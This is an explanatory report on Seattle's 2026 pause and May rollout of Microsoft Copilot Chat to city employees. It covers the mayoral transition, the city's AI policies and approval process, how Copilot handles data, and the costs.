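# Seattle's 2026 pause on Microsoft Copilot for city employees

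## Two mayors and a plan to give city workers an AI chatbot

Early in 2026 Katie Wilson, the new mayor of Seattle, paused a plan to give every city employee an AI chatbot. The chatbot was Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which comes with the Microsoft 365 office software the city already pays for. The administration of her predecessor, Bruce Harrell, had scheduled the rollout for late February, after about 500 employees tried the tool in the autumn of 2025. Those employees kept their access during the pause. KNKX, a local public radio station, broke the news on 19 March in *Mayor Wilson pumps the brakes on Seattle AI chatbot adoption* (2026). The pause ended on 4 May 2026, when Wilson opened Copilot Chat to the whole workforce and announced that the city would block AI tools it had not reviewed and approved. The rollout came a little over two months later than Harrell had scheduled, and Seattle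 has no ban on the chatbot today.

### The city government

Going from 500 users to every employee is a big step in a government of this size. The Associated Press report *Seattle Mayor Bruce Harrell concedes reelection fight to progressive activist Katie Wilson* (Johnson, 2025) gives the workforce as more than 13,000 people. The City of Seattle's *Summary of Position and Full-Time Equivalent (FTE) Changes by Department* lists 13,685 positions in the adopted 2025 budget and 13,946 in the proposed 2026 budget. Each part-time post counts as one position, so the number of people at work will differ somewhat. On the 2025 figure, the trial reached under 4% of the workforce. The largest departments are the police, the electric utility (Seattle City Light) and the water and waste utility (Seattle Public Utilities), so "all employees" includes patrol officers and repair crews as well as people who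 spend the day writing documents. Wilson's proposed budget for 2027 totals $9.1 billion, according to *Mayor Wilson Releases 2027-2028 Proposed Budget, Prioritizing Stability, Safety, and Affordability* (Dalgetty, 2026).

The mayor runs most of this directly. According to Washington 211, a directory of public services, the mayor serves a four-year term, appoints and can remove the heads of the administrative departments, prepares the city budget, and can veto ordinances, subject to override by two-thirds of the City Council. The Council, which passes the city's laws and adopts its budget, has nine elected members, seven from districts and two elected citywide, according to the City of Seattle's *Legislative Glossary*.

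The Information Technology Department, or Seattle IT, tests, approves and runs software for the city's other departments. It has 633 employees and an annual operating budget of $280 million, according to its June 2026 announcement of a new head, *City of Seattle names Shannon Smith new Chief Technology Officer* (2026). The department's head, the chief technology officer, reports to the mayor and sits in the mayor's cabinet.

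The Council influences AI projects mainly through funding. For 2026, for example, it put $750,000 towards an AI tool for building permits, and it had earlier approved a $400,000 matching fund for AI pilots. Copilot Chat needed no such vote because, according to Seattle IT's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026), turning it on added nothing to the city's licence bill. In practice, that left the mayor and the department under her to decide when to roll it out. During the autumn 2025 budget process, the Council did ask Seattle IT for quarterly reports on the AI the city was using, its cost and the lessons from the pilots.

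### What an AI chatbot does, and why it makes mistakes

This kind of chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types. It runs on a large language model, which developers train on a vast amount of human writing. The model picks up patterns in that writing. When a user enters a request (a "prompt"), it builds a reply by predicting what a person would be likely to write. Seattle IT's *City of Seattle Adopts Generative AI Policy*, from 2023, gives the public a similar explanation. "Generative AI" is the wider name for systems that produce text, images, video or code in this way.

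Office workers mostly use chatbots for reading and writing. An employee might ask for a half-page summary of ten pages of meeting notes, or for a first draft of a letter to rewrite. Seattle IT also listed editing, searching for information and analysing files as uses of Copilot Chat.

The tool writes by predicting likely text, which is useful because likely text is often true. But predicting text doesn't involve checking facts, so a false date or an invented regulation can read as smoothly as a real one. Such errors are usually called hallucinations. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Sundberg (2025), in *Harrell Pledges Seattle Will Be AI Leader, Plan Fuzzy on Details*, that a generative system is "very likely to output additional details that just look plausible". She was referring to police reports that software drafts from audio recordings, where an invented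 detail could end up in court. Errors in a staff meeting summary have the same cause but do less harm.

The city's answer is to require a person to review AI output before the city uses it officially, which it calls keeping a human in the loop. Bender doubted that this solves the problem. She told Sundberg that the reviewer can end up taking the blame for an error, which shields the organisation that chose to automate the work. She thought synthetic text has no appropriate uses. Neither Harrell nor Wilson went nearly that far, and their narrower disagreement was about when to release Copilot Chat and on whose terms.

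### The election of November 2025

Harrell, a centrist Democrat with business backing, served three terms on the City Council before he won the mayor's office in 2021. He chaired the technology and innovation committee of the U.S. Conference of Mayors, Sundberg reported, and in 2024 the federal government invited him to join an advisory board on AI safety and security.

Wilson came from outside City Hall. In 2011 she founded the Transit Riders Union, a small nonprofit, and she led campaigns for better public transport, higher minimum wages and stronger protections for renters. She was 43 at the election, a democratic socialist who had never run for office before, and she campaigned mainly on affordability, according to Cascade PBS's *Seattle elects Katie Wilson as its next mayor* (2025). She told reporters that at the start of 2025 she had not planned to run.

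Wilson beat Harrell by more than nine percentage points in the August primary, but the general election on 4 November was far closer. Washington votes by mail and counts ballots postmarked by election day, so totals change for days, and in Seattle the later ballots tend to come from younger and more progressive voters. Harrell led by more than 8,000 votes after the first count, KNKX (2025) reported. He then fell behind and conceded on 13 November. King County Elections (2025) certified the result on 25 November. West Seattle Blog's *ELECTION 2025* (2025) lists the final count as 138,931 votes for Wilson (50.20%) and 136,920 for Harrell (49.47%), a margin of 2,011 votes on a turnout of just under 56%.

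AI seems to have played almost no part in the mayoral election. Nate Sanford, a reporter who covered Seattle's use of AI for two local newsrooms, wrote after the election that the topic had not been part of Wilson's campaign. Her transition team did not answer when he asked how she would approach Harrell's plans (Sanford, 2025, *Seattle hires its first-ever artificial intelligence officer*). The issues in Johnson's account of the race were housing costs, homelessness, public safety and how to deal with the Trump administration. The result is therefore not good evidence of what voters thought about chatbots in city offices, and Wilson took office in January 2026 having made no promise on the subject.

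### Harrell's AI Plan

She inherited a programme that Harrell had launched during the campaign, less than eight weeks before election day. Well before then, in April 2023, Seattle IT had issued an interim policy on generative AI that told employees to get permission before using such a product. A full policy followed that autumn. (Government Technology, a trade publication, dates it to November; the city counts it as in force from October.) Seattle IT later judged this first policy "compliance-centric" and faulted it for setting no strategic direction.

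The 2025-2026 AI Plan was meant to supply one. Harrell presented the 26-page document on 11 September 2025 at AI House, a waterfront work and events space for AI start-ups that the city had helped to found. It came with a revised AI Policy, which set rules for how staff may acquire and use AI and now covered all kinds of AI instead of generative AI alone. The venue suited the plan, which served economic policy as well as city services. In Seattle Office of the Mayor's *Mayor Harrell Launches New Responsible AI Plan and Community Innovation Hackathon Series*, officials described the city as home to nearly a quarter of the country's AI engineers, and the head of the economic development office wanted it to be the "AI capitol of the US".

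The City of Seattle's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program* summarises the plan's four pillars, which include data excellence (better quality and management of the city's data) and infrastructure and compliance (secure systems that can grow). Another pillar is partnerships with universities, companies, nonprofits, other governments and the city's unions. The plan also came with a training programme for staff, from an introductory course for everyone to workshops on data science.

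Harrell's priorities were mostly services that residents would notice:

- Permits came first. The city was working with a company called CivCheck, whose software catches errors in building applications before people submit them, and Harrell's stated goal was to cut processing times in half.
- In public safety, the transportation department was using AI to find intersections where engineering changes could prevent crashes, and the police and fire departments had tested tools of their own.
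- For customer service, the aims were quicker answers and plainer language, including translations that a person checks.

The plan's longer list of priorities included employee productivity, the heading that best fits an office chatbot. Harrell's announcement did not name Copilot; its closest reference was to work on "enterprise deployment of AI-powered digital assistants". Software for checking permit applications got more attention at the launch than Copilot, the tool that would reach the most employees.

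The city had already run about 40 pilots (Sundberg counted 42, of which 24 were still going). The plan was more definite about timing, with Seattle IT to move from pilots toward citywide use of its "first main AI options" between 2025 and 2026. Copilot Chat was the first general-purpose tool to reach that stage. Its trial began the same month, and by February 2026 Seattle IT considered it ready for every employee.

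The plan was vaguer about what this would mean for employees. It warned that AI "shifts the very nature of many jobs" and that the changes would "inevitably create tensions". When asked at the news conference which jobs AI might replace, Harrell said it was "premature" to go into specifics, according to Sanford in *Seattle Mayor Harrell announces new AI plan for city services*. He promised to work with the unions, and Rob Lloyd, then the chief technology officer, said the goal was to empower employees, not replace them. But PROTEC17, a union that represents many city workers, told Sundberg a week later that it had only recently learned of the plan and was still working out how it would affect members. Its director was worried about job cuts but also interested in tools that could improve working conditions. The city's Office for Civil Rights had not helped draft the plan either, though Seattle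 IT intended to include it in a later governance group. This suggests that a new mayor with roots in labour and community organising would find questions left to settle, though it doesn't show that the plan was unsound.

The plan called for a senior official to coordinate AI work across the city's 39 departments, and the city filled that position before Harrell left. Lisa Qian started as Seattle's first AI Officer on 15 December 2025. She has a doctorate in applied physics from Stanford and had worked as a data scientist at Airbnb and LinkedIn, where she was a senior manager. Her job is to develop the city's AI strategy, teach employees about the technology, set ethical standards, advise the mayor and Council, and manage the pilots. She reports to the head of Seattle IT, which spent none of the $400,000 pilot fund in 2025, partly because she started only in December.

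Wilson kept the post and, in the letter that ended the pause, made it responsible for overseeing ethical AI adoption (Seattle Office of the Mayor, *Seattle’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Vision*, 2026). Later that month, Qian discussed the city's approach publicly at an event held by the University of Washington's Center for Journalism, Media and Democracy. Lloyd, whom Harrell had appointed, resigned. Sanford (2026) noted in *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city’s AI chatbot adoption* that news of his resignation came shortly before news of the pause, but did not report any link between the two.

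### Timeline

- April 2023: Seattle IT issues an interim policy on generative AI.
- October to November 2023: The full generative AI policy takes effect.
- August 2025: Wilson finishes more than nine points ahead of Harrell in the mayoral primary.
- 11 September 2025: Harrell announces the AI Plan and the revised AI Policy.
- September to November 2025: About 500 employees test Copilot Chat.
- Autumn 2025: The City Council asks Seattle IT for quarterly reports on AI.
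- 4 November 2025: Election day; Harrell leads the first count.
- 13 November 2025: Harrell concedes.
- 25 November 2025: King County certifies Wilson's win by 2,011 votes.
- 15 December 2025: Lisa Qian starts as AI Officer.
- January 2026: Wilson takes office.
- February 2026: Rob Lloyd resigns as chief technology officer.
- Late February 2026: The planned date for the rollout passes without it.
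- 19 March 2026: KNKX reports the pause.
- 1 April 2026: Seattle IT's first quarterly report lists Copilot Chat as ready for citywide use.
- 4 May 2026: Wilson opens Copilot Chat to all employees and announces the blocking of unapproved AI tools.
- 8 June 2026: Shannon Smith joins as chief technology officer.
- 1 July 2026: Due date of the second quarterly report.
- 22 September 2026: Wilson sends the Council her first proposed budget.
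- 1 October 2026: Due date of the third quarterly report.
- 31 December 2026: Due date of the year's last quarterly report.

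## What Copilot Chat does and what happens to the data typed into it

Seattle tested, paused and then released Copilot Chat, one of two products Microsoft offers organisations under the Copilot name. The other, Microsoft 365 Copilot, costs extra and can also search an employee's mail, meetings and files. Seattle planned a trial of it but shelved the trial before it began. Some news reports about the pause called the tool simply "Copilot". GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, wrote that Wilson had paused the rollout of "Microsoft Copilot".

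### Two products with one name

Both products work through a chat window and can draft, summarise and answer questions. They differ mainly in where they get their material. Copilot Chat was designed to work from what the employee types, pastes or uploads, plus a web search if the organisation allows one. Microsoft 365 Copilot can also search the employee's work data without anyone attaching a file. The table summarises a comparison that Microsoft publishes for customers, and adds later changes and each product's status in Seattle.

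| | Copilot Chat | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fee | None beyond the Microsoft 365 licence | $30 per user per month at list price |
| Work material within reach | Text and files the employee supplies; in Outlook, also the inbox and calendar (business version, 2026) | Mail, meetings, chats and files the employee has permission to open |
| Panel inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Not for large customers since 15 April 2026 | Yes |
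| Service at busy times | Standard, with possible limits | Priority |
| Status in Seattle | Open to all employees since 4 May 2026 | Trial never started |

In its April 2026 report, Seattle IT listed the trial of the paid product as "Paused due to security concerns" and added that it had never started. The department did not describe the concerns or say when it decided to pause the trial.

This was separate from the mayor's pause. The security concerns were about Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Seattle IT had by then cleared Copilot Chat for use across the city. Copilot Chat, the separate product that Wilson held back, had passed its security review. KNKX reported that only one other AI chatbot had passed, a support tool for mapping software that a small number of staff use.

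Microsoft's naming adds to the confusion. It also has a consumer chatbot, Microsoft Copilot, for people who sign in with a personal account. In 2026 it labelled the work products "Copilot Chat (Basic)" and "M365 Copilot (Premium)", and it has since removed "365" from Copilot Chat's full name. In August, Microsoft (2026) announced a single app for work and personal accounts, with a simpler name and clearer visual cues. The account matters more for the data than the name on the screen, because Microsoft's protections for organisations apply when the employee signs in with a work account.

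### One request, step by step

Suppose a Seattle Public Utilities employee has a ten-page draft about pipe repairs. She wants a one-page summary and a note on whether other cities have announced similar work. The steps below are based on *Privacy and protections*, part of Microsoft's technical documentation for Copilot Chat.

1. **Sign-in.** She signs in with her city account, which brings the conversation under the city's contract with Microsoft.
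2. **Prompt and file.** She types the request and attaches the draft. Microsoft stores the file in her OneDrive, the cloud folder for her work documents. The prompt goes to a coordinating program, the "orchestrator", which runs safety checks throughout the process.
3. **Web search.** If the city's administrators allow web searches, Copilot Chat turns part of the request into a short query and sends it to Bing, Microsoft's search engine.
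4. **Language model.** The orchestrator sends the prompt and any search results to a large language model, which writes the reply. Microsoft may use more than one model for this.
5. **Logging.** Before the reply appears, Copilot Chat saves a copy of both the prompt and the reply in Exchange, the Microsoft system that handles the organisation's email.
6. **Answer.** After a further safety check, the reply appears on her screen.

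The conversation therefore leaves a record even if she never uses the summary. Microsoft tells users that their organisation's IT administrators can search the logged prompts, replies and web queries. The organisation also decides how long to keep them, which matters in Seattle because state law can require the city to retain and disclose such records.

Copilot Chat does not retain the attached draft after the session, according to Microsoft, but the uploaded copy is in her OneDrive. One request can thus leave the conversation in Exchange and the file in OneDrive.

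### What Microsoft promises about the data

Microsoft promises not to use prompts or replies, including any work material an employee adds to a prompt, to train its "foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind products like Copilot Chat. It handles prompts and replies as a "data processor", which means it acts on the customer's behalf under a data protection agreement. Microsoft makes a similar commitment for the paid product, saying that it encrypts stored chat history, doesn't use it for training, and lets administrators search it.

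Even with the promise not to train on what employees type, the text still goes to Microsoft's servers, where the model runs, and the city still has to trust the company's security. The promise also doesn't make Copilot's replies more accurate.

Web searches come under different terms. Bing operates outside the protected area in which Microsoft handles Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft states that the search queries aren't covered by its data protection agreement or by its compliance with HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health information. Microsoft becomes the "data controller" for the queries, so it is responsible in its own right for how it handles them. It still promises in its product terms that it won't use the queries to train AI models, improve Bing or build advertising profiles, and that it won't share them with advertisers.

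Microsoft also removes the user's name and the organisation's identifiers from the query, and normally sends a few words instead of the whole prompt. However, it may send a very short prompt in full, and the query can include words from an uploaded file. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user uploads an internal strategy on clean energy and asks whether a company called Fabrikam has announced something similar. Copilot Chat sends Bing the query "Fabrikam clean energy policy announcements", which discloses the subject of the document but doesn't include the document itself.

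That is harmless for a clean energy strategy. It would be less so if the file concerned a complaint against a named landlord and the landlord's name became a search term, because removing the employee's identity from the query does not remove the landlord's.

### The government version

Seattle appears to use Microsoft's Government Community Cloud (GCC), a separate version of Microsoft 365 for federal, state, local and tribal governments. Seattle IT mentioned the GCC when explaining why it had halted a ChatGPT trial. Microsoft aligns the GCC with several government security standards, including the FBI's rules for criminal justice information, which matter for police work.

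The most visible difference for employees is web search, which is on by default in the ordinary business version but off by default in the GCC, according to Microsoft. Administrators can change the setting in either version. When Microsoft brought the paid product to the GCC, it explained the default by saying that sensitive government information "should not leave the GCC compliance boundary". Seattle IT's April report does not include the setting the city chose.

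The search setting affects the quality of answers as well as privacy. With search off, the model can use only its training data and what the employee supplies. WaTech, Washington State's technology agency, told state staff in its guide to the GCC version that the model's training data ran to October 2023. Such a model would have no information about a 2025 city ordinance unless the employee pasted in the text, but it might still give a confident-sounding answer. WaTech advised agencies to stick to low-risk uses.

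The government version also tends to get features later. Copilot Chat began reaching GCC customers only in June 2025, three months before Seattle's trial, and without "agents", add-on assistants that can draw on particular sources or carry out set tasks (Microsoft, 2025). According to documentation from around the time of the trial, Microsoft was offering business customers the GPT-5 model, but Microsoft 365 Copilot in the GCC did not have it yet. Seattle's testers may therefore have used an older model than office workers at private companies, and results from those companies may not apply to the city.

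In the summer of 2026, Microsoft began rolling out an administrator setting for government clouds that stops both products from using sensitive data in web searches (Microsoft, 2026). A city could then allow web searches while withholding material that its rules identify as sensitive. The protection depends on how well those rules identify it.

### Why the paid product carries a different risk

Microsoft 365 Copilot can draw on anything the employee has permission to open in the organisation's mail, Teams chats, OneDrive folders and SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files. For example, an employee can ask what colleagues decided about a project, and the program can find the answer in a meeting record she had forgotten.

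But files are often open to more people than anyone intended, a problem usually called oversharing. For example, a manager might save a spreadsheet of disciplinary cases in a shared folder and mistakenly let the whole organisation open it. The spreadsheet may sit there for years without harm because nobody knows to look for it. If someone then asks Microsoft 365 Copilot about a colleague, the program can use the spreadsheet as a source without breaching any permissions.

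The overly wide file permissions were there before the AI arrived, so better AI wouldn't fix them. The organisation has to find and correct them, which is a big job in a government with 39 departments. Seattle IT's spokesperson, Megan Erb, told GeekWire in March that the city was still working on "data governance and data readiness". She did not connect that work to the shelved trial. The unnamed "security concerns" could plausibly be about oversharing, but nothing Seattle IT published confirms this.

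Copilot Chat avoids most of this risk because it does not search shared files on its own. An employee would first have to find the misplaced spreadsheet and upload it. But Microsoft allows Copilot Chat users to question agents that have access to an organisation's shared files. This could soon matter in Seattle, where Seattle IT planned to introduce Copilot Studio, a tool staff can use to build agents, in the second half of 2026. Seattle IT said each agent would have to pass a review with controls on data access before anyone could use it.

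Administrative controls can also fail. Microsoft's *Classic Outlook Copilot Chat appears available for GCC-M users* documented a fault in the government cloud in July 2025. The older Windows version of Outlook displayed Copilot Chat to people whose administrators had blocked it or withdrawn their Copilot licence. Restrictions on web search still worked. Displaying the tool to the wrong people is less serious than exposing documents, but a city that relies on blocking software needs those blocks to work. This single fault does not show which of the two products is safer.

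### What Microsoft changed in April 2026

On 15 April 2026, while Seattle's rollout was on hold, Microsoft removed Copilot Chat from Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote for users without the paid licence at organisations with more than 2,000 users. Smaller customers kept it there but faced slower service at peak times and prompts to upgrade, according to Barry's *Microsoft Pulls Free Copilot. Here's What Happens Next*. Drexel University's *Copilot Chat change in Office Apps* confirms that the button disappeared for its staff on that date.

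The chatbot remained available in a separate app, on the web and in Outlook. The app also kept agents that create Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from a chat, according to Purdue IT's notice to university staff, *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users*. The change mainly made the chatbot less convenient. Someone editing a report could no longer open it in a panel beside the text, and had to switch to another window and paste or upload the material there.

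In Outlook, by contrast, Microsoft expanded the chatbot's access. *Copilot Chat update* (2026), a Microsoft slide deck for customers, presents access to the whole inbox and calendar as a new feature for people without the paid licence. Previously the chatbot worked with individual email threads. Microsoft still states in parts of its documentation that Copilot Chat cannot reach an employee's mail, which conflicts with the slides. The new access is much narrower than the paid product's access to shared files, but an inbox can hold a lot of sensitive material.

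All this probably applied to Seattle, but the terms for governments may have differed. The blog post *Copilot Chat behavior changes for Microsoft 365 users coming April 15, 2026* (kurtsh, 2026) lists four versions of Microsoft's notice, including one for GCC customers with more than 2,000 users, but reproduces only the version for large business customers.

If the government terms matched, Seattle released a somewhat different product from the one it had tested. On 1 April Seattle IT still described Copilot Chat as a side-panel assistant built into Microsoft 365. Microsoft's change took effect two weeks later, 19 days before Wilson opened the tool to all employees. It would have been less handy for editing documents than that description suggested, and it would have been able to read more of employees' mail in Outlook. A review of cloud software can go out of date quickly because the vendor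 can change the product without the customer installing anything.

### What each product costs

Copilot Chat came with no added licence fee, but the paid product cost $30 per user per month in April 2026, according to Barry. SAMexpert, a software licensing consultancy, still listed that price in June. At that rate, licences for all 13,946 positions in the city's proposed 2026 budget would cost about $5 million a year, a little under 2% of Seattle IT's annual operating budget. Licences for 500 people, the size of the trial, would cost $180,000 a year.

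The $5 million is an upper-end estimate, because a large customer may negotiate a discount and the city would probably not buy a licence for every repair crew. It also uses the list price for businesses. Microsoft describes the paid product as an add-on to its government plans but shows no price on its comparison page. In September 2026 Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 G7, a new government bundle of AI, agents and security tools. The closest business equivalent costs $99 per user per month, compared with $117 for its parts bought separately, according to SAMexpert.

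Copilot Chat has no added licence fee, but it depends on the underlying Microsoft 365 licence, and Microsoft told government customers to expect "pricing updates" in the summer of 2026. Agents can add a charge based on use. Seattle IT warned the City Council that AI vendors would probably keep prices low at first and that costs could rise sharply in later years. Microsoft's April change partly fits that warning, because it removed a convenient feature from Copilot Chat and kept it in the product that costs $30 a month.

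The other costs are mostly staff time. In the May letter (City of Seattle, 2026), Wilson thanked Seattle IT for months of work on cybersecurity, privacy, public disclosure and training. Much of the training was still to come. Seattle IT counted 308 participants in its AI training sessions between May 2025 and February 2026, which is about 2% of the workforce even if no one attended twice. Two Copilot Chat sessions in October accounted for more than 110 of them.

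Employees also have to go back to the original document to check a summary properly, which uses up some of the time the tool saved. Records staff must be able to find and review chats when someone requests them. Seattle IT's April report gives no cost for any of this work. The department left the detailed 2026 costs of its AI software and pilots to its second quarterly report.

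## How Seattle decides whether staff may use an AI tool

Seattle did not need a new purchase or contract to give employees Copilot Chat, because it came with software the city already paid for. The chatbot was still subject to rules that Seattle IT had been writing since the spring of 2023. Employees may use an AI tool for city work only after Seattle IT has approved it. If the city wants to test a tool first, the process is longer and includes two committees, a trial and an evaluation. Parts of this longer process did not exist when the Copilot Chat trial began.

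### The memo and the policy of 2023

Jim Loter, then interim chief technology officer, issued the first rules in a three-page memo on 18 April 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in City of Seattle*, Loter (2023) told employees to file a software request, describe the intended use and get their department's approval before opening an account with an AI service. This applied to free services too, because the city already required all software to go through Seattle IT. Employees could not enter confidential data or personal details about members of the public. They had to label AI-written content, check it for bias and for other people's copyrighted material, and remember that a chat might be a public record. Loter also strongly advised them not to use the technology for critical work.

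Under the memo's one exception, employees needed no permission to use generative AI inside products they already used, such as search engines. That spring, Loter warned in remarks that Seattle IT republished that big software suppliers were starting to build AI into their existing suites, so government staff would encounter it without changing tools. Copilot Chat later reached Seattle this way.

In May 2023 Loter set up an advisory team to help with a permanent policy. Its six outside members came from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI (a Seattle research nonprofit) and the city's volunteer technology board. One was Emily Bender, the linguist who later doubted that human review solves the problem of AI errors. The team held seven one-hour meetings, and its advice appeared on 31 August as the City of Seattle's *Generative AI Policy Recommendations Report* (2023).

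The team recommended that a person review AI output before each official use. In its draft questions for assessing a tool, it added that reviewers should have enough time and expertise to check the output, but the final policy left this condition out. The team also warned that a policy from the technology chief alone might lack authority across departments. It wanted the mayor and Council to adopt AI principles by joint resolution, and it wanted a citywide programme to put them into practice.

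Loter approved the permanent policy on 23 October 2023, and it took effect on 1 November, the day after the memo expired. The City of Seattle's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* opened with seven principles, among them fairness, privacy and explainability, and turned several of the memo's general warnings into duties:

- Departments had to document how a person reviewed AI output, and keep the documentation.
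- Employees had to credit the AI system for every AI-made image or video, and for text that they used "substantively" in a final product.
- Before using a generative AI tool, staff had to apply the city's Racial Equity Toolkit, a procedure for finding out whether a decision would harm some groups more than others.
- Employees could not use any AI product that was unable to keep city data out of its training.

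The policy was looser about confidential data than the memo. Employees could enter such data if suitable security controls were in place, which made a secure workplace chatbot more useful than a public one.

Seattle IT criticised this policy harshly in its April 2026 report to the Council. Besides calling it "compliance-centric" and saying it lacked strategic direction, the department found that it had not focused efforts on the city's priorities, engaged staff and partners, or demonstrated benefits from successful uses. That seems fair as a reading of the text, since the policy was five pages of principles and conditions, and an employee could have followed them all without learning what the city wanted AI for.

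Still, the department was judging its own earlier work while presenting the replacement. The advisory team had recommended an AI strategy in August 2023, so the idea was available from the start. In 2024 Seattle IT postponed major AI investments until between mid-2025 and mid-2026 because products and prices were still changing quickly. That may partly explain why the city didn't adopt a strategy sooner, since it had less need for one while it planned to buy little.

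### What the AI Policy requires

Seattle's September 2025 AI Policy incorporated the 2023 rules. It covers all AI, so software that spots dangerous intersections in traffic video now falls under the same policy as chatbots. The policy also applies to consultants, vendors, contractors, partners and volunteers, according to Government Technology's *Seattle's New AI Plan Builds on Past Work, Updates Policy*.

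The working rules for an employee are fairly short:

- Use only AI tools that the city has approved. Free software needs an AI review as well.
- Check the output for accuracy and bias before using it officially.
- Credit the AI system if a substantial amount of its text ends up in the final product.
- Stay away from the prohibited uses, and do not start a high-risk use without an impact assessment, which examines the harm a use could do and how the city would limit it.

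The policy's prohibited uses include emotion analysis, social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), autonomous weapons and consequential decisions made solely by AI.

Seattle may not let AI alone decide whom to hire. The city can allow AI to screen applicants, but this is a high-risk use and needs an impact assessment. The word "solely" in the policy has caused some confusion. Sanford's account of the September 2025 launch left it out when listing "consequential decisions" among the prohibited uses, and the policy is sometimes wrongly described as an outright ban on AI in hiring.

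The advisory team had been unsure how to classify the use of AI in hiring. Its draft risk table, labelled as early thinking, rated résumé review "unacceptable" but the review of job applications "high risk", one tier lower. The 2025 policy settled the matter by basing the rule on who makes the decision. Some use of AI in the hiring process is already routine. Three city offices use Textio, a writing program that suggests ways to make job postings clearer and less biased.

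In practice, screening can amount to deciding. Suppose a program ranks 300 applications and a recruiter reads only the top 20. The recruiter makes the hiring decision, but the program has in effect rejected 280 people. The city could catch this during the impact assessment and, for example, require the recruiter to read a sample of the low-ranked applications.

Seattle approves AI tools, but the strictest rules apply to particular uses. This also makes a general chatbot harder to oversee than a program that only checks building plans, for which approving the tool is nearly the same as approving the use. A manager with access to Copilot Chat could paste in résumés and ask for a ranking. That use requires an impact assessment, which the chatbot's earlier approval would not provide. The city therefore depends on the manager knowing the rule, so training is a more important safeguard for a chatbot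 than for most software.

Seattle IT has also become stricter about AI built into existing software. Under the 2023 policy, employees could use AI features that a vendor added to an approved product without further approval, unless Seattle IT restricted them. Read literally, that might have covered Copilot Chat, since Microsoft added it to a suite the city already used. By 2026, the department was putting every new request for AI technology through an AI intake, security and privacy review. The city's licences for Tableau, a program for analysing and charting data, include an AI tool called Einstein, but Seattle IT had not started the review needed to enable it because no department had proposed a use for it.

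### The approval route

Seattle IT described the full route for an AI trial in its April 2026 report:

1. **Request.** A department fills in a standard form. It describes the problem, the value it expects from the tool and how the project would comply with the city's AI rules.
2. **Staff review.** The AI Officer convenes a group of specialists, the AI Request Review Group. They consider whether AI is the right technique, whether the business case holds up and whether the city already owns something that would do the job.
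3. **Go or no-go.** The AI workgroup of the Mayor's IT Subcabinet decides whether the trial should proceed. It brings together leaders of key departments, the Mayor's Office and the City Budget Office.
4. **Technical review.** Specialists examine the tool's architecture, security and privacy. The chief information security officer is responsible for security controls, and the chief privacy officer coordinates the review of AI products bought through Seattle IT, including a fact sheet about the vendor.
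5. **Trial.** Employees use the tool for a limited period.
6. **Evaluation.** The department reports on business impact, user experience, technical performance and compliance, using the AI Plan's proof of value test.
7. **Decision to scale.** The city decides whether to extend the tool to everyone who could use it.

The workgroup decides before the detailed security and privacy review, so specialists don't spend weeks on a product that no one in charge wants. A tool that gets a go decision in step 3 can still fail in step 4. Seattle IT stopped its plans for ChatGPT over compliance and public records concerns, and its plans for Microsoft 365 Copilot over security concerns.

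Some projects have also ended at the evaluation stage. Seattle IT listed 20 pilots in April 2026. The city had decided to expand three, had dropped four after testing them, and had paused or cancelled five. The rest were running, about to begin, under review or awaiting a decision. The police department dropped CaseGuard, which blurs faces and licence plates in body-camera video, because it did not meet the trial's requirements. It also dropped a tool for answering staff questions about policy and law that proved low-risk but also low-reward. The transportation department found that a crash-analysis program saved time but would take too much money and staff work to run at full scale.

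All three expansions involve Microsoft's Copilot products: Copilot Chat, the agent-building tool Copilot Studio, and a human resources chatbot for Seattle Public Utilities that staff built in Copilot Studio after comparing it with a rival. Seattle IT had learned that prototypes from outside consultants and vendors could be difficult and expensive to connect to the city's systems, so this pattern does not show favouritism. But judging tools by how easily they integrate will tend to favour the company whose software the city already runs, and that advantage grows as more tools depend on the software.

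Some AI products skip the pilot stage. Seattle IT keeps a separate list of approved AI software, which had 22 products in active use in April 2026. By then, 17 departments had taken software through Seattle IT's review. One product, Corti, has been in use since 2019, well before the city had an AI policy. It analyzes the first 30 seconds of a 911 call and flags less urgent medical cases that a nurse line could handle. The flag is only a visual cue to help with dispatch decisions.

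### How Copilot Chat went through

Copilot Chat went through a shorter review, mainly because the city's full process was not yet in place. Seattle IT held the first staff training on 18 August 2025 and began the trial the next month. The AI workgroup was formed in late 2025, and the department was still developing its procedures that year. Lisa Qian, the AI Officer who convenes the staff review group, started after the trial had finished.

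| Stage | Copilot Chat |
|---|---|
| Request | Seattle IT was the lead department |
| Staff review | The AI Officer who convenes the group had not yet started |
| Go or no-go | The workgroup's procedures were still in development |
| Technical review | Passed |
| Trial | September to November 2025, about 500 employees |
| Evaluation | Favourable, based on what users reported |
| Decision to scale | Seattle IT listed "City-wide deployment"; Wilson held back the rollout until 4 May 2026 |

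Seattle IT therefore sponsored Copilot Chat, tested it, reviewed it and judged the results. An IT department is a natural sponsor for an office chatbot, and Seattle IT had the expertise to check the security. But step 3 exists so that people from outside the department can ask whether a project is worth doing, and there is no sign that anyone did so before this trial. The workgroup existed by February 2026, when Seattle IT considered Copilot Chat ready for every employee, and it may have looked at the results then.

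I would not read too much into the missing committees. 

### What a mayor and the Council can do

The mayor can influence approval at several points. The Mayor's Office sits on the workgroup that approves trials, which considers, among other criteria, whether a project fits the priorities of the mayor and Council. The mayor also appoints the chief technology officer, who is responsible for the AI Policy. The City of Seattle (2026) announced on 18 November that Shannon Smith had been sworn in as permanent chief technology officer.

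Wilson intervened later in the process, at the decision to expand a tool's use. Seattle IT's description of the process does not name who makes that final decision, and a successful technical review does not oblige the city to release a tool on any particular date. The review can establish that a chatbot is secure enough and that its testers liked it. The decision on whether and when to give it to all staff depends partly on jobs, training and public trust, which a new mayor may weigh differently from the last one.

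The April report came out between those two decisions. In it, Seattle IT listed "City-wide deployment" as the outcome of the Copilot Chat trial, although only the trial's participants had access at the time. The department said the report covered work from the previous administration through early 2026, and that later reports would reflect Wilson's AI strategy.

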